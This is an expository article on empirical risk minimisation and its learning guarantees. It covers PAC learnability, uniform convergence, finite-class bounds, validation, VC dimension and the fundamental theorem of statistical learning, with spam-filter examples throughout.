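# Empirical risk minimisation and its learning guarantees: what they establish and what they assume about the hypothesis class

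## What empirical risk minimisation is and what a learning guarantee says

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is a general method for learning from examples. Someone fixes a set of candidate prediction rules, collects data, and then picks a candidate that makes the fewest errors on those data. Fitting a straight line by least squares is also ERM, but it minimises the sum of squared errors instead of the number of mistakes. *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (van der Laan, 2026) describes ERM as a central tool of both statistics and machine learning.

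Statistical learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies when empirical risk minimisation works. Its main results are proven guarantees that, for suitable sets of rules, the chosen rule will probably do almost as well on new data as the best rule in the set. These guarantees do not establish how well the best rule does.

### A spam filter in the theory's terms

The simplest setting is binary classification, in which every input gets one of two labels. In spam filtering, for example, an input x is an e-mail, represented in practice as a list of features such as the words it contains. Its label y is 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail. A hypothesis h is a function from inputs to labels, such as the filter that labels a message spam if it contains the word *lottery* and legitimate otherwise.

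The theory assumes that a probability distribution D over pairs (x, y) governs which e-mails arrive and how often e-mails with given features are spam. The features need not determine the label. For example, two newsletters can contain the same words although the user asked for only one of them, and D then gives the label "spam" a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Nobody knows D, but the learner has a training sample S of n labelled e-mails, each drawn independently from D. Statisticians call such examples independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.

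The 0/1 loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The risk of a filter, L(h), is its expected loss on a fresh e-mail from D, which is the probability that it mislabels that e-mail. The empirical risk, L_S(h), is the share of the training sample that it mislabels. A filter that gets 30 of 1,000 training e-mails wrong has an empirical risk of 3 per cent. Its risk may be 2 per cent or 5 per cent, and nobody can calculate it without knowing D. ERM therefore uses the sample in place of the unknown distribution and minimises the empirical risk.

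Minimising empirical risk without restricting the hypothesis class can fail badly. *Understanding Machine Learning*, by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, describes a filter that memorises every message the user has marked as spam and rejects only exact matches. As long as no message appears in the sample under both labels, this filter has zero empirical risk. But it is nearly useless, because it lets through all spam that isn't in the sample. A filter that looks for telltale words can generalise to new messages, though it may misclassify some messages in the sample.

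The learner first restricts the search to a hypothesis class H, chosen before seeing the data. H might contain every filter that reacts to a single word, all decision trees of a certain size, or all neural networks with a certain layout. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, stress that ERM takes two inputs, the data and the class. ERM returns a member of H with the lowest empirical risk on S, breaking ties by any rule. Changing H will usually change the filter learned from the same thousand e-mails, and without H the output is undefined.

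The user's choice of the class H also expresses assumptions about the problem. Sterkenburg and Grünwald interpret adopting H as assuming that it contains a classifier with a risk far enough below one half to be useful. The definition of ERM does not specify how to search H for the minimiser, which is a hard computational problem for some classes.

### The guarantee, read slowly

The standard guarantee goes by the name of PAC learnability, for "probably approximately correct". In the form that Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, gives it, a class H is learnable if there are a learner A and a sample-size function m(ε, δ) with the following property. For all ε and δ between 0 and 1, for every distribution D, and for every sample size n of at least m(ε, δ),

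> P[ L(A(S)) ≤ min L(h) + ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

where S consists of n independent draws from D and the minimum runs over all h in H. Read aloud for the spam filter: whatever distribution the e-mails come from, if the learner sees at least m(ε, δ) of them, then with probability at least 1 − δ its filter errs at most ε more often than the best filter in H.

Because the function m comes before "for every distribution", the required number of e-mails depends only on the class, ε and δ, not on the distribution of the mail. A user can calculate it before seeing any messages. If the order were reversed, so that each distribution had its own sample size, the guarantee would be much weaker. Some number of e-mails would always be enough, but a user who does not know D could not tell which number. Van der Laan draws a similar contrast with the looser large-sample statements common in statistics, which hold only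 from some sample size that may be arbitrarily large.

"With probability", on the other hand, comes after the distribution in the statement. D is fixed, though unknown, and the probability is only over the random draw of S. The guarantee doesn't treat some distributions as more likely than others, so it is the same for a user with very odd mail as for everyone else.

δ limits the chance of drawing a sample so unrepresentative that learning goes wrong. When that doesn't happen, ε limits how much worse the learned hypothesis can be than the best member of H. Suppose ε is 0.02 and δ is 0.05, and many firms each train a filter on their own sample from the same stream of mail. In the long run, at most one firm in twenty will get a filter more than two percentage points worse than the best in H. The guarantee puts no limit on how much worse those firms' filters can be. Neither number can be zero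 in general, because a sample could by chance consist of the same message n times, and even a good finite sample misses some rare kinds of mail.

This is the agnostic form of the definition, which assumes nothing about how well H suits the problem. The realizable form assumes that some member of H has zero risk, so it covers only the distributions for which that is true. The minimum in the formula is then zero and the guarantee becomes absolute, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's risk is at most ε. This is a far better guarantee, but for spam it requires assuming that one of the filters under consideration never makes a mistake, which hardly anyone would accept. A learner that meets the agnostic definition also meets the realizable one, because setting the minimum to zero in the agnostic guarantee gives the realizable guarantee.

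### Why one law of large numbers is not enough

The empirical risk of a fixed filter h is an average of n independent zeros and ones, each with expectation L(h), so by the law of large numbers it converges to L(h) as n grows. This suggests, but does not prove, that minimising empirical risk comes close to minimising risk.

The law applies to a filter fixed before the sample is drawn, but ERM uses the sample to choose the filter that makes the fewest errors on it. Suppose there are 1,000 filters, each of which gives every possible e-mail a fixed label by coin toss. Each filter has a risk of about 50 per cent. On a sample of ten different e-mails, a given filter gets all ten right with probability 1 in 1,024, but the chance that at least one of the 1,000 does so is about 62 per cent. When this happens, ERM returns a filter with an empirical risk of zero and a risk of about 50 per cent.

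More data would fix this particular case, because a thousand coin-tossing filters have practically no chance of producing a perfect score on a hundred e-mails. For some classes, no amount of data helps. Let H contain every filter that marks as spam only the exact messages on some finite list. Suppose half of all mail is spam and no exact message has any noticeable chance of appearing twice. By the law of large numbers, the empirical risk of any list written in advance settles near one half. But for every sample, H also contains the list of exactly those messages that were spam in that sample. That filter has an empirical risk of zero and a risk of one half, however large the sample is.

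ERM needs the empirical risk to be close to the risk for every hypothesis in the class at once. *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (Vapnik and Chervonenkis, 1971) begins with the difference between one event and a class of events. Bernoulli's theorem, the oldest law of large numbers, concerns the frequency of a single event, while many applications require judging a whole class of events from the same sample. Vapnik and Chervonenkis warn that convergence over the whole class can fail even in very simple examples. For a classifier h, the event is "h mislabels the input". Its frequency in the sample is the empirical risk of h, and its probability is the risk.

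A class has the uniform convergence property if, for every ε and δ, there is a sample size, the same for every distribution, from which on

> P[ for all h in H: |L_S(h) − L(h)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The ordinary law of large numbers has "for all h" outside the probability, so each filter, taken alone, is unlikely to have a training error far from its true error. Moving "for all h" inside the probability gives the stronger guarantee used here, that probably no filter in the class has such a gap.

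Once a class has this property, the case for ERM takes one line. Suppose the sample is one on which every gap is at most ε. Write ĥ for the filter that ERM returns and g for a best member of H. Then

> L(ĥ) ≤ L_S(ĥ) + ε ≤ L_S(g) + ε ≤ L(g) + 2ε.

The first step applies the uniform gap to ĥ. The second holds because ERM chose ĥ to minimise error on the sample, so g can't do better there. The third applies the gap to g. Only the first step needs the uniform version of the law of large numbers, because ĥ depends on the sample and could be any member of H. The ordinary law would cover the best filter g, which depends only on D and H and is therefore fixed before the sample is drawn.

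The factor of two arises because the sample can overstate one filter's risk and understate another's. With gaps of up to one percentage point, filters with risks of 3 and 5 per cent can both have a sample risk of 4 per cent. ERM may then pick the worse one, whose risk is two percentage points higher. To end up within ε of the best, it is enough that the gaps on the sample are at most ε/2. Uniform convergence therefore implies agnostic PAC learnability, with ERM as the learner.

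Sterkenburg and Grünwald consider "anti-ERM", which returns the member of H with the most errors on the sample. The same reasoning, with best and worst swapped, shows that the classifier it returns is close to the worst in the class. There is thus a provable reason to prefer ERM to anti-ERM, given the same data and the same H.

### Where the theory came from

Two lines of work with different motives led to these definitions. In one of them, Vapnik and Chervonenkis drafted their results by July 1966, announced them in 1968 and published the proofs in 1971. Bottou (2013) points out in *In hindsight* that the three-page announcement already stated the purpose of a uniform law of large numbers, which "is necessary in the construction of learning algorithms". Learning machines were then a popular subject at the Institute of Automation and Remote Control in Moscow. The 1971 paper gives a sufficient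 condition for uniform convergence that does not depend on the distribution, which makes a guarantee "for every distribution" possible. Glivenko's older theorem on the convergence of empirical distribution functions follows as a special case.

Leslie Valiant came to the subject from the theory of computation. In *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), he asked which classes of logical rules a machine could learn from examples in a feasible number of steps. He assumed that the target rule belongs to the class (the realizable setting) and required the learner to run in polynomial time. This means that its running time may grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem and of the precision wanted. He allowed errors in only one direction, so a spam filter that met his definition would never throw out a legitimate message and would miss at most a small fraction of the spam. A single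 parameter limits both that fraction and the chance of failure, though Valiant remarks that two separate parameters would be more precise. Sterkenburg traces the name "pac-learning" to a 1988 paper by Angluin and Laird.

Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues joined the two lines of work in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989). They kept Valiant's question, gave error and confidence separate parameters, ε and δ, and set running time aside to ask first whether learning is possible at all. Drawing on the Russian work, they showed that in the realizable setting a class is learnable, with a sample size that holds for every distribution, exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Any method that always returns a hypothesis with no errors on the sample, as ERM does in the realizable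 setting, learns a class with finite VC dimension. David Haussler, one of the co-authors, formulated the agnostic version in 1992.

### Which part of the error the guarantee covers

Bottou credits Vapnik and Chervonenkis's later work with a further clarification. Arguments that a machine learns, they showed, come apart into three questions: how well the class can approximate the truth, how well the sample identifies a good member of the class, and whether a computer can find that member. With computation set aside, the first two correspond to two pieces of the risk:

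> L(ĥ) = L(g) + [ L(ĥ) − L(g) ].

The first piece, the risk of the best member of H, is the approximation error. The second, the amount by which the chosen filter's risk exceeds the best member's risk, is the estimation error, also called excess risk. PAC learnability limits only the estimation error.

Suppose H contains only filters that react to a single word in the subject line, and the best of them errs on 40 per cent of all mail. With a sample large enough for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, ERM returns a filter that errs on at most 41 per cent of mail, with probability at least 95 per cent. Ten times as many e-mails might bring that down to 40.3 per cent, but even unlimited e-mails would not bring it below 40, because the approximation error does not depend on the sample. Now suppose a second class has the same sample-size function, but its best member errs on 2 per cent of mail. With the same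 number of e-mails and the same probability, ERM returns a filter that errs on at most 3 per cent. The theorem gives both classes the same guarantee, although the first filter is hardly worth installing and the second is a good product.

Some of the 40 per cent error may be unavoidable. If spam and legitimate mail often share the same subject lines, even the best possible function of the subject line makes mistakes, say on 10 per cent of messages. The other 30 points come from restricting the search to single words. Some textbooks use "approximation error" for only those 30 points, but here it covers all 40. A richer class can lower this error, but it also gives ERM more filters that may fit the sample by chance and do badly on new messages. No learner can succeed on every problem without some restriction or preference of this kind.

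If the risk and empirical risk of every filter in the class differ by at most ε, the lowest empirical risk is within ε of the lowest risk, so training shows the user roughly how good the best filter in the class is. If that filter errs 40 per cent of the time, the lowest error rate on the training e-mails will be about 40 per cent, and the user can discard the result. Uniform convergence does not provide that number before the data are in. If the user then switches to another class and runs ERM again on the same e-mails, the original guarantee no longer applies, because the candidates now include every filter in every class the user might have chosen after seeing the first result.

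## A finite list of rules

Uniform convergence is easiest to prove when the hypothesis class is a finite list. Suppose a user picks 1,000 words before looking at any mail, and H contains one spam filter per word, which marks a message as spam if the word occurs in it. The user then collects n = 10,000 labelled e-mails. Two standard inequalities are enough to bound the differences between the filters' training errors and their risks, and so to show how well ERM does.

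### From one filter to a thousand

Take a single filter h, fixed before anyone draws the sample. By the law of large numbers its empirical risk eventually approaches L(h), and Hoeffding's inequality adds a rate:

> P[ |L_S(h) − L(h)| ≥ ε ] ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, trace the inequality to a result that Chernoff published in 1952 and Hoeffding generalised in 1963. The right-hand side does not depend on D or h, so the same bound holds for every filter and every stream of mail. With 10,000 e-mails and ε = 0.02, the right-hand side is about 0.0007. A given filter's training error therefore differs from its risk by two percentage points or more in fewer than one in a thousand such samples.

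The union bound extends this to all the filters at once. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so adding up Hoeffding's bound over the whole list gives

> P[ some h in H has |L_S(h) − L(h)| ≥ ε ] ≤ 2|H| exp(−2nε²)

where |H| is the number of hypotheses. For 1,000 filters and ε = 0.02 the right-hand side is 0.67, which isn't much of a guarantee. But the user can instead choose a tolerable chance of failure δ, set the right-hand side equal to it and solve for ε:

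> ε = √( ln(2|H|/δ) / (2n) )

With δ = 0.05, 2|H|/δ is 40,000 and its natural logarithm is about 10.6. Dividing by 20,000 and taking the square root gives 0.023. So with probability at least 95 per cent, the training errors of all 1,000 filters are within 2.3 percentage points of their risks. The risk of the filter ERM chooses is then at most 4.6 points, or twice that margin, above that of the best filter on the list.

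Solving for n instead gives the sample-size function that the definition of learnability requires. ERM comes within ε of the best filter if each gap is at most ε/2, and 2 ln(2|H|/δ)/ε² examples are enough for that. For the 1,000 filters and a shortfall of two points, that is about 53,000 e-mails, whatever distribution they come from. Every finite class is therefore agnostically PAC learnable, with ERM as the learner.

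The 4.6-point bound is somewhat loose, because only the filter ERM picks needs a bound that covers the whole list. For the best filter, Hoeffding's inequality for a single filter is enough, which gives 1.4 points and lowers the total to 3.7. Sterkenburg and Grünwald prove that, averaged over the samples ERM might receive, its risk exceeds the best filter's by at most √(ln|H|/(2n)), or 1.9 points in the example. The best filter's gap drops out because its training error equals its risk on average. This bound is lower partly because it is a weaker guarantee, under which ERM can still do much worse on a few samples.

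### How slowly the gap grows

The formula depends on the length of the list only through its logarithm. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, it gives the following values.

| Rules on the list | Uniform gap, in points | How far ERM may fall short of the best rule, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.4 | no choice to make |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 1 million | 3.0 | 5.9 |
| 1 billion | 3.5 | 7.0 |
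| 2^1,000 | 18.7 | 37.3 |
| 2^10,000 | 58.9 | more than 100 |

If the user also wants filters that react only when two given words occur together, about 500,000 filters join the list and the gap rises from 2.3 to 2.9 points. This increase matters little if one of the new filters is much better than any of the old ones. To keep the gap at 2.3 points, the user needs about 6,500 more e-mails each time the list becomes a thousand times longer. Halving the gap for the same list takes even more data, four times as many e-mails.

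Singling out one rule from a list of 2^k takes k yes-or-no choices. The last two rows show that, with 10,000 examples, the guarantee is weak when k is 1,000 and vacuous when k is 10,000.

The result also covers some classes that look infinite. A filter might add up suspicious features and compare the total with an adjustable threshold, which could be any real number. A computer that stores the threshold in 64 bits can represent at most 2^64 such filters, and for a list of that length the gap is 4.9 points. With ten adjustable numbers, the gap is 15 points. But the guarantee then depends on the machine's number format, which has nothing to do with spam.

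Both inequalities are also loose. The union bound adds up the failure probabilities as though no sample could be misleading for two filters at once. But filters for *lottery* and *jackpot* may flag nearly the same messages, so that nearly the same samples are misleading for both and the bound counts them twice. Hoeffding's inequality has to cover filters with a risk of 50 per cent, whose training error on 10,000 e-mails typically fluctuates by half a percentage point. For a filter with a risk of 2 per cent, the typical fluctuation is only 0.14 percentage points. Sterkenburg considers such pessimism a legitimate reservation about these guarantees, which hold for every distribution, including those a user could confidently rule out. Sterkenburg also cites experiments that Cohn and Tesauro reported in 1992, showing that much smaller samples can be enough in practice.

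### Before the data and after

The uniform gap supports two statements about ERM's choice, which Sterkenburg derives separately in a 2026 follow-up to the paper on Occam's razor. Before collecting data, the user knows that ERM will probably come within 4.6 points of the best filter. After training, the user can add the gap to the observed error to get an upper limit on the chosen filter's actual risk, which Sterkenburg calls a "what-you-see-is-what-you-get" guarantee.

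Suppose two users apply the same 1,000 filters to different streams of mail. One gets a best training error of 4 per cent and can certify a risk of at most 6.3 per cent. The other gets a best training error of 38 per cent and learns that the chosen filter's risk is between 35.7 and 40.3 per cent. The first user could not have promised a low risk before the e-mails came in, because whether any of the 1,000 words separates spam from legitimate mail depends on the unknown distribution.

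The certificate covers every filter on the list, not just the one that ERM returns. If the first user prefers a filter with a training error of 5 per cent because it is easier to explain to customers, its risk is at most 7.3 per cent. If the list is too long to search completely and a user settles for a fairly good filter, the upper limit on that filter's risk still applies, but the user can no longer claim that its risk is within 4.6 points of the best filter's.

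The bound on a filter's risk is much tighter if the filter makes no errors on the training sample. A filter with risk above ε classifies all n independent e-mails correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is no more than exp(−εn). By the union bound, the probability that any such filter on the list makes no errors is at most |H| exp(−εn). Setting this equal to δ gives ε = ln(|H|/δ)/n, or about 0.1 per cent for the 1,000 filters, compared with 2.3 per cent from the general formula. The argument does not assume that a perfect filter exists, but the tighter bound applies only if some filter makes no errors on the sample.

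### Test sets and validation

The same calculation applies to a held-out test set, with a list of one. The user trains a filter on some e-mails, by any method, and then measures its error on others that played no part in the training. Because the filter does not depend on the test e-mails, Hoeffding's inequality applies without a union bound. With 10,000 test e-mails and δ = 0.05, the measured error is within 1.4 points of the risk, whether the filter came from a list of 1,000 or is a neural network with a billion adjustable weights. But the test error does not show whether the class contained a better filter.

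The user can't train on e-mails set aside for testing. If the user has 10,000 e-mails and sets aside half, the test gap is 1.9 points, while the training gap for the 1,000 filters widens from 2.3 to 3.3 points. For a list this short, the bound from the training error on all 10,000 e-mails is nearly as tight as the one from the test set, and ERM can use twice as much data to choose a filter. For a very rich class, the bound from the training error guarantees little or nothing, and a test set is usually the practical way to find out how good the result is.

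Often the user has several learning methods and wants to choose among their results. Sterkenburg and Grünwald analyse a simple procedure for this, called two-fold forward-validation. It runs m learning algorithms on the first half of the data, which produces m predictors. It then returns the predictor with the fewest errors on the second half. The second step is ERM over a list of m rules. The list depends on the first half of the data, but it is fixed before the second half comes into play, so the bound for finite lists applies with n/2 in place of n. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that

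> expected risk of the returned predictor ≤ lowest expected risk among the m algorithms + √( ln m / n )

where both expectations are averages over samples. For 20 algorithms and 10,000 examples, the last term is 1.7 points. The comparison is with the best algorithm after training on half the data. What that algorithm could have achieved with all the data does not enter the bound.

Forward-validation is useful when training error is no guide to which rule is best. The k-nearest-neighbour method labels a new message by a majority vote among the k most similar training messages. With k = 1, every training message is its own nearest neighbour, so the training error is zero (unless identical messages carry different labels) and ERM would pick k = 1 almost every time. With 10,000 e-mails, forward-validation chooses among at most 5,000 values of k, and the error rate of the chosen k is on average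 at most 2.9 percentage points above that of the best one.

Full two-fold cross-validation swaps the halves and repeats the procedure. M-fold cross-validation splits the data into M parts and uses each in turn for validation. Sterkenburg and Grünwald state that similar bounds hold for any fixed M, with a different constant. The mathematics is harder for leave-one-out cross-validation, where each validation set is a single example.

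Cross-validation can do poorly when the number of candidates grows exponentially with the sample size, as it does in variable selection. With 200 measurements on each of 200 patients, a predictor could use any of 2^200 subsets of the measurements, and the last term of the bound is 83 points.

### Two misuses

All of these guarantees require the user to fix the list before seeing the data used to evaluate it. Otherwise, someone could build a filter that memorises 10,000 e-mails, treat it as a list of one rule, and conclude from the same e-mails that its risk is at most 1.4 per cent, even if its actual risk is one half.

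Reusing a test set can lead to a less obvious version of the same mistake. Suppose someone generates 1,000 filters that label messages by coin toss, scores each on the same 10,000 test e-mails, reverses every filter that gets fewer than half right, and combines all 1,000 by majority vote. The combined filter classifies about 60 per cent of the test e-mails correctly, but only half of new mail. This ten-point gap is far larger than the 1.4 points allowed for a single rule. The correct list contains every majority vote that could have resulted from reversing or keeping each filter, which makes 2^1,000 rules and allows a gap of 18.7 points. More generally, the gap for k rules chosen in advance grows like √(ln k / n), but it can grow like √(k/n) if each new rule may depend on the scores of earlier ones.

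People who are trying to build good predictors seem to overfit much less than this. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) examined over one hundred competitions on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests. Competitors could repeatedly check their progress on a holdout set that determined a public ranking, while a separate test set, used only once, determined the final ranking. Roelofs and colleagues compared the two rankings and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. This is reassuring about common practice, but it describes how competitors behave, and the bound for a single rule still does not apply to their submissions.

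A user who plans several attempts can account for them in advance. Van der Laan points out that giving each of K learned predictors a failure probability of δ/K is enough to control them all at once, and that this typically adds a ln K term. If the user decides beforehand to try 50 vocabularies of 1,000 words each, the list has 50,000 filters and the gap is 2.7 points instead of 2.3. The shares of δ need not be equal, and rules with shorter descriptions can get larger ones.

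The other misuse is to read δ as the probability that this particular filter is bad. Once the user has trained a filter, its risk is a fixed number that either exceeds the certified limit or does not. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf make the same point about confidence intervals, the ranges that statisticians report around an estimate. A 95 per cent interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value on 95 per cent of samples, but this does not mean that the true value has a 95 per cent chance of lying in an interval already computed from one sample.

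The difference matters when people report results selectively. Suppose 1,000 firms each use 10,000 independent cases to test one rule for predicting whether a currency will rise in the next hour, and the movements are unpredictable. Every rule then has a risk of 50 per cent. On average, at most 50 firms will get a test error more than 1.4 points from 50 per cent. A firm can certify a risk below 50 per cent only if its test error is more than 1.4 points below 50 per cent. If only firms with such certificates advertise, every advertised certificate is false, although the method still fails with probability at most δ.

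### Is the guarantee about the right thing?

Critics can use this point to object to the whole approach. These guarantees are frequentist, meaning that their probabilities describe how often a procedure succeeds over repeated samples. But the user has only one sample and wants to know about the one filter selected with it. Sterkenburg concedes that, strictly speaking, the guarantees support no conclusion about the selected hypothesis except that a reliable method selected it. A test set doesn't remove the difficulty, because its bound is frequentist too.

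One reply is that the question was always about the method's reliability. Someone who has to choose a learning method before seeing the data cannot ask about a particular filter, because none exists yet. At that point, a method that comes close to the best filter on at least 95 per cent of samples, whatever the distribution, is a good choice. This reply justifies using ERM, but it doesn't yet establish what the user should believe about the filter ERM produces.

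Sterkenburg describes two ways of taking that further step. The first follows the statistician Ronald Fisher: either the training error is close to the risk or something exceptional has happened, and it is reasonable to rule out the exceptional case. The second follows Jerzy Neyman in assessing a policy over the long run. A user who always acts as if the training error is close to the risk, for instance by discarding a filter with a high training error, will go wrong only a small fraction of the time. Sterkenburg does not try to settle the matter and accepts that frequentist guarantees provide a justification.

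Both arguments work better for the spam filter than for the currency traders. A reader with good reason to think that currency movements are unpredictable should conclude from a startling test result that the exceptional case has occurred. Neyman's long run includes all 1,000 firms, while the reader sees only the few that advertise. The user of the spam filter has no such reason to distrust a low training error, and has not picked the result out of a thousand others.

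The user would need a prior to calculate the probability that this filter is bad. A prior is a probability distribution over the possible streams of mail, chosen before seeing the data. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf grant that Bayesian statistics, which uses priors, leads to simpler and more intuitive statements about results, but they note that different priors can give very different answers on the same data. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound need no prior, so the probabilities they give are only about samples.

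## Half-planes, sine curves and other infinite classes

Many useful hypothesis classes have infinitely many members. Suppose a filter marks a message as spam if capitals make up more than a share a of its letters. Every real number a between 0 and 1 gives a different filter, and the union bound grows with the number of filters, so here it is infinite. Rounding a to 64 bits would make the bound finite, but would again tie the guarantee to the computer's number format. Georgia Tech's *Theory of Generalization*, a set of lecture slides, suggests a better approach. If the samples that are misleading for different filters largely overlap, a guarantee may hold for a much bigger class than the union bound allows.

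### Counting labellings instead of filters

For this class the overlap is very large. Filters with thresholds of 20.1 and 20.2 per cent differ only on messages whose share of capitals lies between the two, and a sample may contain no such message. If we sort 10,000 sample messages by their share of capitals and move the threshold from one end to the other, the labels change only when the threshold passes a message. These infinitely many filters therefore produce at most 10,001 different labellings of the sample, out of 2^10,000 possible labellings.

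Vapnik and Chervonenkis define the growth function of a class, G(n), as the largest number of labellings the class can produce on any n inputs. For thresholds, G(n) = n + 1. The filters that mark as spam only the exact messages on some finite list can label any n different messages in every possible way, so G(n) = 2^n, the largest possible value.

|H| cannot simply be replaced with 10,001 in the formula for finite lists, because that formula requires a list fixed before the sample is drawn, and the 10,001 labellings depend on the sample. Two filters that agree on the sample can also have different risks, because they may disagree on other messages. The proof by Vapnik and Chervonenkis solves both problems, but its bound has worse constants.

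### Shattering and the VC dimension

A class shatters a set of inputs if its members can label that set in every possible way. The VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, or infinite if there is no largest one. To prove that a class has VC dimension d, it is therefore enough to find one set of d inputs that it shatters and show that it shatters no set of d + 1.

Thresholds have VC dimension 1. A threshold of 10 per cent marks a message with 20 per cent capitals as spam, and a threshold of 30 per cent marks it as legitimate, so the class shatters a single message. It cannot shatter two, because no threshold marks the message with the lower percentage of capitals as spam and the other as legitimate.

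Intervals have VC dimension 2. Suppose a filter marks a message as spam if its length is between a and b characters. With two messages of different lengths, the filter can catch both, neither, or either one alone, depending on a and b. With three, it cannot catch the shortest and the longest without also catching the one in between.

Suppose a filter uses two features, so that each message is a point in the plane, and marks as spam every message on one side of a straight line. The class of such half-planes has VC dimension 3. If three points do not lie on one line, a line can leave all three on the same side or cut off any one of them from the other two. That makes four ways to split the points, and either side may be the spam side, so all eight labellings are possible. Three points on one line cannot be labelled in all eight ways, but the definition requires only one set of three that can.

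Half-planes cannot shatter four points, wherever the points lie, because any half-plane that contains two points also contains the segment between them. If the four points are the corners of a quadrilateral whose diagonals cross, no line can separate spam from legitimate when the ends of one diagonal are labelled spam and the ends of the other legitimate, because the crossing point would have to be on both sides of the line. Otherwise, one point lies in the triangle formed by the other three, which may be flattened into a segment, and no half-plane can contain those three and leave out the fourth.

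The same argument works for any number of features, k. For any k + 2 points, there are multipliers, not all zero, that add up to zero and make the weighted sum of the points zero, because these conditions give k + 1 equations in k + 2 unknowns. If the points with positive multipliers form one group and those with negative multipliers form the other, the two groups share a weighted average, so no flat boundary can separate them. In a tutorial on statistical learning theory, Bousquet, Boucheron and Lugosi give the VC dimension of linear classifiers on k features as k + 1.

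VC dimension also applies to finite lists of hypotheses. Shattering d inputs takes at least 2^d hypotheses, so the 1,000 single-word filters have a VC dimension of at most 9. The VC dimension can be far below the limit set by the number of hypotheses. For example, a list of a million thresholds has VC dimension 1.

### A second sample that nobody collects

The proof that a finite VC dimension is enough for uniform convergence starts with an imaginary second sample S′ of n examples, called a ghost sample. Suppose some filter's error on the real sample S differs from its risk by more than ε. Even if the filter was chosen using S, it does not depend on S′, so its error on S′ is within ε/2 of its risk with probability at least one half, as long as n is at least 2/ε². In that case, its errors on S and S′ differ by at least ε/2. So the probability that some filter's error on S differs from its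 risk by more than ε is at most twice the probability that some filter's errors on S and S′ differ by at least ε/2.

This step removes the risk, which depends on the whole unknown distribution. The remaining problem depends only on how the filters label 2n messages, which they can do in at most G(2n) ways.

The next step makes that list of labellings independent of chance. Pair each message in S with one in S′, toss a fair coin for each pair, and swap the two messages if it comes up heads. All 2n messages are independent draws from the same distribution, so the swaps do not change any of the probabilities. One can therefore hold the 2n messages fixed and treat only the coin tosses as random. The list of at most G(2n) labellings is then complete before the first toss, and the union bound applies to it. For any one labelling, the two halves differ by at least ε/2 only if the coins happen to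 put many more of its errors in one half than in the other. The probability of this is at most 2 exp(−nε²/8). Vapnik and Chervonenkis originally averaged over all reorderings of the 2n examples instead of swapping pairs, and they omitted the derivation of the last estimate as simple but long. Together the steps give

> P[ some h in H has |L_S(h) − L(h)| > ε ] ≤ 4 G(2n) exp(−nε²/8).

This is useful only if G(2n) grows more slowly than the exponential term shrinks. If G(2n) were 2^(2n), the right-hand side would exceed 1 at every sample size. The Sauer–Shelah lemma excludes this for every class with finite VC dimension d:

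> G(n) ≤ C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d) ≤ (en/d)^d for n ≥ d,

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i inputs out of n, and e is about 2.718. The growth function thus doubles with every additional input up to n = d, and from then on it grows no faster than a fixed power of n. For thresholds the sum is exactly n + 1. For half-planes and 10,000 messages it is about 167 billion, which is tiny compared with 2^10,000.

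Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove the lemma from a stronger claim, that the number of labellings a class produces on a set is at most the number of subsets of that set it shatters, counting the empty set. The proof is by induction on the number of inputs. Let x be one of the inputs. Each labelling the class produces on the other inputs extends to x in one way or two, so the total number of labellings is the number on the other inputs plus the number that extend in both ways. By the induction hypothesis, the first number is at most the number of shattered subsets without x. The labellings that extend in both ways form a class of their own, and whenever that class shatters a subset, the original class shatters the same subset with x added. So, by the same hypothesis, the second number is at most the number of shattered subsets that contain x. Adding the two bounds proves the claim. If the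 class shatters no set larger than d, every shattered subset has at most d members, and the sum above gives the number of subsets that small.

Several mathematicians found the lemma independently. Sauer proved it in answer to a problem of Erdős, while Shelah, with Perles, needed it for a theory in mathematical logic. In their 1971 paper, Vapnik and Chervonenkis gave a slightly weaker form and also counted the labellings for half-spaces, which generalise half-planes to any number of features. They treated each input as a hyperplane in the space of possible weights. Filters whose weights lie in the same region between the hyperplanes label all the inputs alike, so counting the regions gives the number of labellings.

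### The fundamental theorem

For binary classification with the 0/1 loss, the results combine into what textbooks call the fundamental theorem of statistical learning. In Sterkenburg's version, the following four statements about a class H are equivalent:

- H has the uniform convergence property.
- H is learnable.
- ERM learns H.
- H has finite VC dimension.

The ghost-sample proof shows that finite VC dimension implies uniform convergence, which makes ERM a successful learner. It remains to show that a learnable class must have finite VC dimension. If H has infinite VC dimension, then for every n it shatters some set of 2n inputs. Suppose all mail comes from such a set. A learner that has seen n messages has no information about the labels of the others, because for every way of labelling them, some member of H fits those labels and the ones already seen. So no sample size is enough for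 every distribution.

The quantitative version gives the number of examples that agnostic learning requires. Up to constant factors, it is

> (d + ln(1/δ)) / ε²,

both for uniform convergence and for the best possible learner. Twice the VC dimension therefore requires roughly twice as many examples. In the realizable setting, the requirement falls to between (d + ln(1/δ))/ε and (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε, and some learners other than ERM can avoid the extra factor ln(1/ε).

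The Sauer–Shelah count leaves a factor of about ln n in the bound that the agnostic formula doesn't have. A finer argument called chaining removes this factor. It uses the fact that labellings differing on only a few inputs have nearly the same error. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, credit this step to Talagrand (1994). They also recall that for some classes the rate d/ε² is unavoidable even if the input fully determines the label. Agnostic learning can therefore need this many examples without any label noise, just because the true rule lies outside H.

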